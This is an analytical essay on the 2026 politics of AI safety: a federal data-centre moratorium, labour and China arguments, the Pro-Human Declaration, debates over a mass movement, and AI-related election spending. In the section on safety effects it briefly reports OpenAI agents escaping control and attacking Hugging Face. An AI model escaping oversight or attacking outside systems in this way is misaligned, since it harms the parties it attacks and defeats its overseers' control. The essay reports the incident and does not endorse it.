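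The building trades want the construction work. The electricians' union, the IBEW, has given its members a social media post that opposes any ban on the grounds that it would eliminate "good-paying union jobs". Sean McGarvey, president of North America's Building Trades Unions, told the crowd at the groundbreaking in Saline Township that America's ability to lead depended partly on its ability to build, an argument that a national-security official could also make.

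Most of the job figures come from industry. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said a moratorium would eliminate "hundreds of thousands of high-wage jobs", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* cites an industry figure of 4.7 million jobs that data centres supported in 2023. Neither figure is a count of construction workers. Totals like the 4.7 million usually include jobs at suppliers and at the shops where employees spend their wages, so most of those jobs would survive a pause on new buildings.

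Faiz Shakir, Sanders's chief political adviser, responded to the building trades by telling Politico that a "short-term infusion" of union construction work was little help if AI then destroyed many more permanent jobs. This is a reasonable argument about the working class as a whole, but electricians would have to give up existing jobs to protect others that may or may not be in danger. The bill promises union labour on every data centre built after the pause, which the building trades would normally welcome, but they would have to trust Congress to end the pause.

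The AFL-CIO sided with its construction members. Shuler had rejected a moratorium in June, and Chrissy Lynch, who heads the federation in Massachusetts, argued that hospitals and universities need data centres too. A safety group that endorsed this bill to win over organised labour would please the nurses but annoy the national federation. The Iron Workers had supported SB 1047, but that bill did not threaten their members' jobs.

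### Would a pause hand the lead to China?

Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, responded to the bill by refusing to "help hand the lead in AI to China". He agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a moratorium would amount to waving a surrender flag. After the midterm elections, the economist Daniel Lacalle made the argument at greater length in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift* (2026).

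The argument against a pause is roughly that developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train better models and serve customers, and the chips need buildings with a great deal of power. If the United States stopped building data centres, companies would build abroad or not at all, and the American lead would shrink because China would keep building. Lacalle adds that China is short of chips because of American export controls, while America is short of electricity and public consent. A moratorium would make America's shortage worse while China works on its chip shortage.

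A one-year pause would not erase the United States' large lead over China in AI computing power. By Lacalle's figures, 72 percent of the AI computing power acquired worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If China doubled its amount while the American amount stayed the same, the United States would still have more than three times as much.

Lacalle reasonably replies that the rate at which countries add computing power matters more than how much they already have. The United States acquired 78 percent of the new computing power in the first half of 2026, and the bill would stop nearly all of its additions. The bill would also stop upgrades, and if courts decide that this includes replacing old chips with new ones, existing American sites would fall behind too. Lacalle also cites an expected rise in Chinese data-centre capacity from 32 gigawatts at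 the end of 2025 to more than 60 by 2030, but this is weaker evidence, because data centres are of little use for frontier AI without the chips to fill them.

The claim that construction would move abroad fits less well with the bill's text. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Leicht said that Australia could host a few gigawatts fairly quickly, and that building in allied countries could suit both sides. The bill would block much of this by banning exports of chips and servers for AI data centres or large-scale training to any country without laws comparable to those it demands of Congress. Probably no country has such laws, so the ban would at first cover Australia and Britain as well as China. Factories in Taiwan make many of the chips to American designs, so the ban's effect would depend heavily on whether the Commerce Department applied it to those chips, as it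 does with existing controls.

This clause includes the total ban on chips for China that a China hawk would want, but it also cuts off America's allies. Huang's warning about giving Huawei a protected market would apply to much of the world.

Sanders's office defends the ban as a way to "stop a global race" to eliminate jobs or build an AI that destroys the planet. The ban would slow other countries, but China makes some of its own chips and already owns many American ones. Sanders accepts that the United States can't solve the problem alone. He called for cooperation with China in an interview relayed by Ekonomist's *ABD'li Senatör kontrolsüz süper yapay zekaya karşı uyardı*, a Turkish report, and recalled that Ronald Reagan had negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev on nuclear weapons. The Chinese experts on his April panel gave this hope some support, though neither Zeng nor Xue can commit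 Beijing to anything. Zeng said there was still no practical way to keep superintelligence safe, according to the transcript by Pekingnology, a newsletter on China.

The moratorium would also start without any agreement from other countries to slow down. The bill's findings cite Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as supporters of slowing down, but both said they would want other countries to do so too. A separate bill from Sanders and Representative Casar, announced in September, would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until there are federal safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements.

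Leicht thinks a one-sided slowdown of frontier development would be like an "asymmetric treaty", because it would restrain what America does best and give China time to build its own chip industry. He would want limits on that industry in exchange, but doubts that anyone could verify them. He also mentions a more hopeful possibility, that Chinese developers mostly follow American ones and would slow down when the Americans did. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. But the risk to the American lead grows with the length of the pause, and the bill sets no end date.

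### Would a pause on building make AI safer?

No leading safety organisation seems to have publicly endorsed or opposed the bill, not even the Future of Life Institute, despite Tegmark's talks with Sanders and the two appeals in the bill's findings. Their reasons can only be guessed at. ARI has an obvious one, since it wants faster permits for data centres, and the bill would be hard to reconcile with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's programme for keeping America ahead of China.

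The organised support comes from environmental and other advocacy groups. Food & Water Watch's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025) announced the first national letter three months before Sanders introduced his bill. The letter was about energy, water and utility costs, and its signatories included Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. More centrist environmental groups did not join, according to E&E News' *Lawmakers oppose greens’ call for data center moratorium*. By June 2026 the campaign had grown to more than 520 organisations, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), and its letter had added job losses to its concerns. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, supports a time-limited moratorium in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* so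 that states and towns can write their own protections.

Leicht doubts that a pause on construction would do what safety advocates want, because it wouldn't pause development. A developer that couldn't get more chips would have to divide those it has between serving customers and training its next model, and it might well decide to serve fewer customers. AI would then spread through workplaces more slowly, which would largely satisfy people worried about their jobs but not those worried about loss of control. Leicht points out that the most frightening scenarios involve models that developers use internally, which could be stolen, or could escape as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

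Those agents ran an unreleased model on existing hardware, so neither a ban on new data centres nor federal approval before release would have stopped them. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If, for illustration, they doubled their efficiency every year, the chips already installed would do the work of four times as many after two years.

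The pause can still be defended on safety grounds. Lacalle puts the industry's planned spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at $690 billion or more, which suggests that companies don't expect efficiency alone to produce the next models. A freeze of a year or more would therefore probably slow frontier development in the United States, and companies that wanted to build again would have a strong reason to press Congress for safety rules. But halting work on the models themselves is a more direct way to slow development, and it doesn't depend on whether data-centre construction continues. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that before his December speech, Amodei had announced that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models for fear of losing control of them.

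The politics of data centres have also pulled attention away from human extinction, even though the moratorium bill's main sponsor regards it as the greatest danger. In June Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a national moratorium until the country could protect its "air, water, and power bills", in the words of his office's *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium*. Congress could meet that condition without requiring any tests of AI models. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make state regulators consider charging large data centres for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats then blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). No measure on frontier models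 has come near the majority it won in the House.

### Republicans who oppose data centres

In the summer of 2026, New York became the first state to impose a data-centre moratorium. In June, the legislature passed a one-year pause on permits for sites above 20 megawatts, according to The Jersey Vindicator's *U.S. Rep. Frank Pallone backs national moratorium on AI data centers* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul, a centrist Democrat, did not sign the bill at first but ordered a one-year pause herself. A White House official replied that Democrats wanted to "weaken America's competitive edge over China", according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map*.

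The official's account omits many Republicans. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott stopped grid approvals for data centres of 75 megawatts or more in August and environmental permits in September. Lacalle, a critic of Sanders, complains that this put almost a fifth of planned American data-centre capacity at risk of delay. Humans First, the conservative group behind the May letter on testing, organised protests against data centres, and its spokesman told Republicans to "stop pretending like this is not an issue". People familiar with the administration told Axios that the group had no influence there.

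An ABC News poll found that 66 percent of Americans opposed building more data centres in the country, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). Sanders says that 46 of the 47 communities that voted on the question in November chose to pause or limit construction. Communities that put the matter on the ballot probably had more opponents than most.

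Opposition to data centres is therefore not confined to the left, but the federal bill is associated with it. All 15 of its House sponsors at the end of August were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Republican proposals have been about the grid, water and local control, and a Texan who opposes a data centre because of its noise does not necessarily support federal approval of AI models or sharing out the industry's wealth.

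### Where the bill stands

Sanders introduced the Senate bill without a cosponsor, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee and the House bill to two committees, but neither had advanced by the end of August. When the House Energy and Commerce Committee prepared to vote on data-centre energy bills in July, the moratorium was not among them (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*).

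The midterms improved the bill's chances somewhat by giving Democrats control of both chambers. On 17 November, House Democrats, two members-elect and Food & Water Watch gathered outside the Capitol to call for its passage, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The House Democrats included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which decides how bills reach the House floor. The current Republican chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, Brett Guthrie, remained firmly opposed (Patteson and Merino (2026), in *Daily on Energy*).

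States may act before Congress does. When New Mexico legislators proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By December the governor-elect, Deb Haaland, had promised to order a pause on her first day, and Republican senators were drafting their own rules, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the original sponsors, worried that the new supporters would weaken the regulations that followed.

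The federal bill is very unlikely to pass before it expires on 3 January, when the new Congress begins. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and they would still face a possible veto from Trump and opposition from Democrats such as Fetterman. Sanders has said he will reintroduce his superintelligence bill in January. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, is preparing a "mega data center bill" on electricity costs, water, land and secret agreements with local officials (Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*). Landsman's bill would let construction continue, and its published outline has no provision on testing AI models.

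## The Pro-Human Declaration and the dispute over a mass movement

Chip controls won support in both parties and the data-centre moratorium won it mostly on the left, but each campaign dealt with one subject. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles on subjects ranging from superintelligence to children's chatbots. The institute wanted unions, progressives and conservatives to endorse all of them, and many did. Safety advocates had already been arguing for months about whether to build a popular movement at all, and the declaration gave them a real coalition to examine.

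### A private meeting in New Orleans

Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, spent months talking to possible partners and tried out the idea at a meeting in Manhattan. In January 2026, about 90 people gathered at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that church leaders, conservative academics and union representatives attended, and that nobody knew who else was coming until they entered the room. She puts the meeting in early January, but the institute's copy of the text gives the dates as 26 to 28 January.

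The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. It had invited people from the industry in 2017, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed a set of 23 principles that it had organised. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's futures programme, told Nguyen that companies tend to dominate any meeting they attend because of their size and money. Her colleague Anthony Aguirre said that people they had once worked with now ran corporations racing their rivals to build human-level AI.

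The institute wrote the preamble itself. Its press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), describes several workshops at which coalition members wrote the principles before the New Orleans meeting ratified them. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend but helped with the drafting. At least 94 percent of those present approved each principle. That is strikingly high for such a mixed group, though the institute had chosen the guests, and the text avoids most of the questions on which they were likely to disagree.

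### What the signatories ask for

Most of the principles on catastrophic risk come under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge". The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. They want operators to be able to shut down powerful systems promptly, and developers not to design systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. If it isn't obvious that people could control a highly autonomous system, they want an independent body to review it before development begins and have the power to forbid it. ARI's minimum for a federal law is much milder, since it would let developers build a model and then test it before release.

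The Pro-Human Declaration gives work less attention than its preamble suggests. The preamble warns of a "race to replace" people as creators and carers and then in most jobs, but only two principles come close to employment policy. One is that society should share AI's benefits broadly, and the other is that decisions about how AI transforms work need democratic support. The declaration includes no right to bargain over new technology, no limit on dismissal by software, and no promise of notice or retraining. An employer could replace half its staff without clearly breaking any of the 33 principles. The AFL-CIO had asked for much more in its programme five months earlier.

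Many of the other principles deal with children, privacy and honesty. Under these principles, companies should not exploit children's emotional attachment to chatbots, should test chatbots for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, and should label AI-generated content. The law should not treat AI systems as persons, and courts should hold developers liable for defects. Some executives should face criminal penalties for prohibited systems aimed at children or for catastrophic harm. Parents' groups and churches care a great deal about several of these principles and probably would not have come to New Orleans to discuss model testing.

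The declaration has no principle on China, chip exports, data centres or preemption. Its ban on superintelligence therefore doesn't address whether the United States should stop if China doesn't, which is the first question a national-security official would ask. Joe Allen of Humans First, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme, told Nguyen that participants had quickly agreed AI alone should not run lethal autonomous weapons, but the published text mentions only weapons of mass destruction. In the days before its release, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models in autonomous weapons without human oversight, so a broader principle on weapons would have put the signatories on one side of that dispute.

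Leaving these questions out allowed people with very different politics to sign. It also postponed difficult decisions, because a bill has to specify which models it covers, who reviews them and what happens to state law. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, said in its endorsement that the provisions on liability and competition would need more detail before they became policy.

### Who signed, and who did not

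The individual endorsers listed on the declaration's site include Weingarten, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The site also lists the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Walter Kim, who leads the National Association of Evangelicals. Among the organisations listed are the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

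The AFL-CIO did not sign. The institute at first told journalists that the federation had, and Nguyen's article carries a correction identifying the signatory as the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. The signatories include unions for teachers and performers, but not the Teamsters, whose members drive lorries, or the building trades unions, whose members build data centres.

Accounts of the declaration sometimes name supporters who are not listed on its site. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes Bannon, Nader, Beck and Bernie Sanders as recent endorsers, but Sanders's name does not appear there. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, said that AI was the only issue on which the four were "fighting for the same thing".

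Encode, PauseAI and ControlAI signed as organisations. ARI and the Center for AI Safety did not, although several of their employees signed as individuals. Neither has given a reason, but signing would perhaps have most damaged those two groups' standing with security officials, because the text would prohibit superintelligence and does not mention China. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, is not among the endorsing organisations either, though the Future of Life Institute's page for the New Orleans meeting lists two of its researchers. Rice and Philip Reiner, who served on Obama's National Security Council, give the declaration well-known names in national security, but they are unlikely to impress officials who work for Trump.

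Weingarten told Nguyen that her union could put only limited pressure on legislators by itself, but that they would worry if it came as part of a coalition with other unions, religious groups and some conservatives. The institute also paid for a campaign of up to $8 million called Protect What's Human, with advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

The institute also gave labour some support. In the spring, 40 organisations, led by the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and three other groups, sent Congress a letter asking it to put workers at the centre of federal AI legislation and warning how employers' use of AI could endanger workers' rights. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter had gone to Congress. The gesture was small, but a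 year earlier none of the sponsors of SB 1047 had registered support for California's bill on dismissal by software. If unions expect something in return for backing safety measures, signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than campaigning for a ban on automated ports.

### Separate messengers for left and right

A single text can win endorsements from people who would never appear together, but winning over their followers is harder. Some groups have tried using messengers each audience already trusts. Humans First began this way. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes a staff with a director for each side. Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump, worked with conservatives, and Alexander McCoy, a former Marine and climate campaigner who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, worked with the left.

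Humans First held a cross-party meeting in a New York church in March 2026, but the cross-party arrangement ended a month later. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, the group then announced that it was made up of "grassroots conservatives" fighting for an America First AI policy, with Kremer in charge. In May it sent Trump the letter asking for compulsory tests of frontier models.

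The new identity helped because the White House could hardly dismiss Bannon and three dozen church leaders as left-wing, but it also gave critics on the right an easy line of attack. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, reported that one of the group's organisers, Jeremy Ornstein, had spent years in the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group that opposed Trump. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* claimed that nearly everyone on the group's early Instagram account worked for organisations linked to effective altruism. Both articles are hostile, and the second is a polemic. But NBC News had independently reported the Sunrise connection, and the New Orleans participant list shows Ornstein working in "movement strategy" at the Center for AI Safety.

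Kremer's past also caused trouble at a local protest. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* describes how Spaziani, a local campaigner, ran a protest against a data centre with Humans First as co-host. Journalists kept asking her about Kremer, who had helped organise the events of 6 January 2021 in Washington. Spaziani said she belonged to neither the left nor the right and tried to bring the conversation back to the data centre. Allies on the right can therefore cause problems for a campaign as easily as allies on the left.

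The Alliance for Secure AI uses the same name with both parties and relies on people with contacts in each. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, signed the conservative letter in May. Its policy director, Riki Parikh, worked for Democratic senators Michael Bennet and Mark Warner and was later a senior counsellor at the Department of Homeland Security. According to his biography for the New Orleans meeting, his job is to build bipartisan support for enforceable safeguards. Because the group is openly bipartisan, it is less vulnerable to exposure than a conservative brand with progressive founders.

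A newer group, Humans in Control, is trying to build a mass membership while remaining cross-party. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and Jon Warnow took over as executive director in August. It ultimately wants countries to agree not to build AI that people can't control, on terms each country could verify. It hopes to make AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 election, so it is too early to judge whether it will succeed.

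### Leicht's case against a mass movement

In 2025, Leicht had argued against all such efforts in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He wrote it two weeks before the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers about extinction from superintelligent AI. He expected the book and the protests of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt frontier development, to encourage funders to build a popular movement, which he thought would probably do more harm than good.

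Leicht argues that researchers don't yet know which laws would make advanced AI safe, and that their best guesses change as the technology does. A movement that had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would now be defending a demand that nobody could carry out. A mass movement can't drop such a demand as quickly as a small group of experts can, because its members joined for the demand and may see a change as betrayal. Leicht's example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one policy but could not move them on to another afterwards. In his view, the safety measures that legislators are most willing to pass, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protection, are too modest to draw large crowds to a protest.

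He also thinks a movement would have no good way to tell whether it was winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to speed limits and show their supporters why, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories might even make things worse, for instance if developers stopped releasing their best models but kept using them internally.

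People worried about AI mostly worry about jobs, the environment, inequality or the power of technology companies, so a movement would have to appeal to those worries to grow. Leicht expects that safety advocates would then lose control of it to other causes, whose demands are easier to explain and satisfy.

His last objection is that paid organising could make the support less credible. He argues that when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the state-law moratorium in 2025, senators listened to Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn because they believed both spoke for real voters. Legislators who hear from 5,000 angry people take them as a sign of what many more people think. If they learn that a foundation paid to organise those people, they can no longer assume this, and they may also start to doubt people who organised without such funding.

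Expert groups would suffer as well. Research on protest movements suggests that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public can tell the two apart. In AI safety, radicals and moderates often share donors, so Leicht expects opponents to blame the experts for whatever the protesters do.

He recommends narrow groups that can honestly claim to speak for a particular constituency. Encode is his model, because it combined youth advocacy with work on AI-generated images of child abuse. He also suggests groups for workers and for artists. He therefore objects to safety advocates building a broad movement and hoping to steer it, rather than to labour politics itself.

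### How the predictions have held up

Much of what Leicht feared has happened at least once. Humans First became the target of the accusation that he predicted, and its October programme included visa restrictions, which have nothing to do with safety. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a video producer who had turned to campaigning, as its director of public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. (Sherman said that he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the laboratories.)

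On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally. Industry figures, including OpenAI's Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" in general. Leicht had expected opponents to treat the whole field this way.

His argument about changing demands looks weaker. The computing threshold in SB 1047 reappeared in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill a year later, and advocates have asked for tests of frontier models throughout. The details change quickly, but the slogan "test it before you release it" has lasted. The Hugging Face attack also gave campaigners a visible event to talk about, though a year without such an attack would not prove that the danger had fallen.

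The evidence on manufactured support is mixed. The White House partly met Humans First's request in June, despite the group's origins, but it had already been considering tests. A conservative letter with well-known signatories may also be weak evidence for or against a theory about mass movements.

### The climate comparison

Some safety advocates would impose a stricter discipline than Leicht would. They accept that the movement has to engage in politics to get the licences, limits on computing power and treaties it wants, but they want its members to keep quiet about everything else. One of them imagines an astronomer who has found an asteroid with an even chance of hitting the Earth. Between appearances before Congress, she posts constantly about housing policy. Her views on housing may be right, but people would begin to wonder how worried she was about the asteroid.

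These advocates draw their warning from climate action, which became a left-wing cause in the United States despite the broad appeal of saving the planet for our children. On this account, industries threatened by climate policies spent decades and a great deal of money presenting the subject as partisan. The policies also involved regulation and international coordination, which the left already wanted. Activists then took positions on many unrelated issues, which confirmed what sceptical Republicans had been told to suspect. AI safety has a similar weakness, because "regulate technology companies" sounds left-wing before anyone explains it. The advocates conclude that bipartisan support never lasts by itself, so the movement has to find champions in each party and give each party its own reasons to care.

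The history doesn't show how much of this the activists could have prevented. If industry money was mostly responsible, silence about housing would have prevented very little. The AI industry is already spending in the same way. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump accuse "doomers" of holding back American progress and of favouring Anthropic. Advocates can't stop these attacks by being disciplined, but they can avoid making them easier.

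Others doubt that AI will divide people along the same line. Environmentalism has supporters in some right-wing parties, and AI might more naturally divide nationalists, who want their own country to win, from internationalists, who want a treaty. The alliances over chip exports fit that idea better than a simple left-right split, since Warren and Banks both backed tighter controls than a Republican White House wanted.

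### The case for ordinary voters

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, published by the AI news site Transformer, is the fullest reply to Leicht. The "normies" of the title are people outside the technical and philosophical circles where AI safety began. Those circles deliberately avoided the public for years, partly for fear of setting off an AI race. The fear had some basis, because a bestselling 2014 book on superintelligence by the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But meanwhile, industry lobbyists, populist politicians and a few violent individuals filled the space the advocates had left.

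A protest in San Francisco in March 2026 shows the problem. It drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, with signs that a passer-by might not have understood. Their main demand was that each company commit to pausing if all the others did. McCoy told Transformer that rich men in San Francisco talking about extinction would never bring out a crowd, but that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would. He traces all these concerns to a small group of investors and executives who answer to nobody. He argues that Congress will pass something on AI whatever safety advocates do, and that the groups with organised supporters will decide what is in it.

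Sherman makes the same case with an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, and a company is building a data centre behind the local school. One child spends hours on ChatGPT, and another wants to leave college for a job in construction. None of them is thinking about superintelligence, but all have a reason to listen. Sherman himself worries most about extinction, but he says advocates must take "side roads" to reach that subject.

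Transformer also responds to the fear that other causes will displace concern about extinction. A poll by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. On this view, the advocates have nothing to lose, because a cause ranked last can only get into law as part of a larger package.

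That conclusion is too strong. California's SB 53 and Illinois's audit law both passed while extinction was at the bottom of the list, without a mass movement or a package of rules on jobs. The best-known package, the data-centre moratorium, has not passed. Still, SB 53 falls far short of the international halt that many of the San Francisco protesters want. Narrow expert advocacy has won narrow laws, but nobody has shown that it could win a treaty. If a treaty is necessary, Leicht's modest approach may reliably achieve too little.

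Transformer's readers raised other difficulties in their replies. One thought the proposed movement would look like the left's existing causes with AI added, and that a purely left-wing movement could not sway a right-wing administration. He suggested that conservatives would respond if the same future were instead described as one where people live on government payments and can no longer improve their lives by working hard.

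Another reader objected to McCoy's principle that a movement should centre on the people most affected, arguing that extinction would affect everyone equally and that an AI acting against its operators is a different problem from an employer replacing staff. The reader is right that the mechanisms differ, and a law against one will often do nothing about the other. But McCoy's claim is about who will turn up to a protest, and people with different problems can still vote for the same candidate.

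Leicht told Transformer that he recognised the "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else and had no solution to it. Some advocates are now trying to close it by paying YouTube creators. ControlAI's own videos attracted just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a creator reached 1.6 million. The creators don't always agree with their sponsor. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode that ControlAI sponsored, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

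### What voters say when asked

The Future of Life Institute's own survey, *New Poll* (2026), is the most direct evidence on whether the declaration's demands divide the parties. It polled 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February. Eighty percent preferred keeping people in charge of AI, while 10 percent preferred fast progress with few rules. Keeping people in charge was the choice of 89 percent of those who voted for Harris in 2024 and 73 percent of those who voted for Trump. Sixty-nine percent of respondents supported prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and 9 percent opposed this.

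The two groups differed by 16 points, a small gap by American standards, and a majority of each chose the same side. But the first option combined human control with privacy, protection for children and accountability for companies, so someone who cared only about children would have chosen it too. The second option did not mention China or any other argument for speed that a national-security official would raise. SB 1047 did noticeably worse in the poll its opponents had helped to word than in the one its sponsors preferred. The institute's figures probably overstate support in a similar way.

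The survey results also don't settle whether talk of extinction draws attention away from jobs, or the reverse, because respondents could agree with every statement. A legislator with one free week before the recess has to choose between the two subjects, and the Seismic ranking suggests which one most voters would want dropped.

### The organised left and the laboratories

The most ambitious argument for an alliance with the left concerns the movement's past. Some critics within the movement say that a dislike of left-wing politics made safety-minded people too trusting of business. They took jobs at frontier companies to make AI safe, and the companies then raced one another and worked with the military. People from the left, on this view, would have distrusted the profit motive from the start and opposed the companies from outside. The left-wing newsletter post that appealed to organisers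 in August 2026 also says the movement has undervalued the left, but it focuses more on slowing frontier development now.

There is some truth to this. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and became one of its critics, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in the movement risk being "too cozy" with the companies. Party politics is a less plausible cause. Most people at the laboratories are probably engineers who like interesting work and have no strong politics. Those who joined for the sake of safety generally thought that someone would build advanced AI anyway and that careful people should be involved, and a socialist with that view might have joined too.

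The critics also complain that the movement worries too little about power. A system that obeys its owners perfectly would still be dangerous if it let a few of them rule everyone else, and rules that restrict advanced AI to a handful of approved companies could help them do it. The declaration devotes a heading to this concern, "Avoiding Concentration of Power", and it is probably the one the left and the safety movement can share most sincerely.

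The main obstacle to an alliance is that much of the left doesn't believe AI works as its makers claim. Someone who thinks AI is a fraud will want to stop companies from using it to cut wages or deny benefits, but has no reason to spend a union's money on testing whether a model can escape human control. Supporters reply that the left is large and already includes prominent people who fear extinction. Sanders clearly does, and Nathan Robinson of *Current Affairs* changed his mind after using the systems. Some of the other writers they cite seem to mention the end of the world mainly as a figure of speech, in essays about how AI is ruining culture.

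Doubters also point out that Republicans hold the presidency until January 2029, and that Hawley, Blackburn and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida have shown concern about AI. The Future of Life Institute has acted on both arguments. In the same month, it published a declaration with the Progressive Democrats of America and announced a partnership with DeSantis's state agencies to protect families from AI companion apps.

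## Election spending on AI and the 2026 midterms

The Future of Life Institute courted both parties with a declaration and partnerships. Other advocates spent money on the 2026 midterms, mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Public First supported candidates of both parties who favoured regulating AI. Guardrails Alliance mostly attacked candidates who had the AI industry's support. Both groups opposed Leading the Future, a network funded by technology investors and executives.

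### Who paid

Former members of Congress Chris Stewart (R-Utah) and Brad Carson (D-Oklahoma) launched Public First, according to Blavity. The network consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs: one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million early in the year and Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) puts Anthropic's total at $40 million by November.

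This money is hard to trace through election filings. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that the network's Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, had raised $20.74 million by the end of September. About 94 percent of it came from other parts of the network, mainly the nonprofit, which doesn't have to disclose its donors.

The progressive organisers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 as a voice for technology workers, parents and unions. It had raised about $5 million by then and hoped to raise at least $15 million more. Gage lists employees of AI companies, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors among its funders. The teachers' union had signed the Pro-Human Declaration, and the professors' union supports the data-centre moratorium. Their funding of an AI campaign went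 further than unions had gone in 2024, when they only endorsed SB 1047.

At its launch, the alliance asked for disclosure of training data, limits on how autonomously AI systems may act, liability for what those systems produce, and protection from surveillance. The limits on autonomy come closest to addressing catastrophic risk. None of the four would stop an employer from automating a job.

Leading the Future wants a single, light federal law to replace state rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. In April the group announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But Citation Needed, which tracks political money from technology companies, found only $75.8 million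 in the filings of the group's three super PACs around July. Part of the announced sum was probably pledges.

The advocates of regulation seem to have outspent the industry's network. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which supports regulation, spent more than $63 million by its own count, and that the industry's Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Gage uses federal filings up to 6 November, which record what super PACs spent for or against particular candidates. She finds that groups favoring regulation, including Guardrails Alliance and a similar group, spent $44.4 million and the industry's side spent $27.9 million. State races, which federal filings leave out, may explain some of the difference between the two counts. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the same elections, more than all these groups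 together.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

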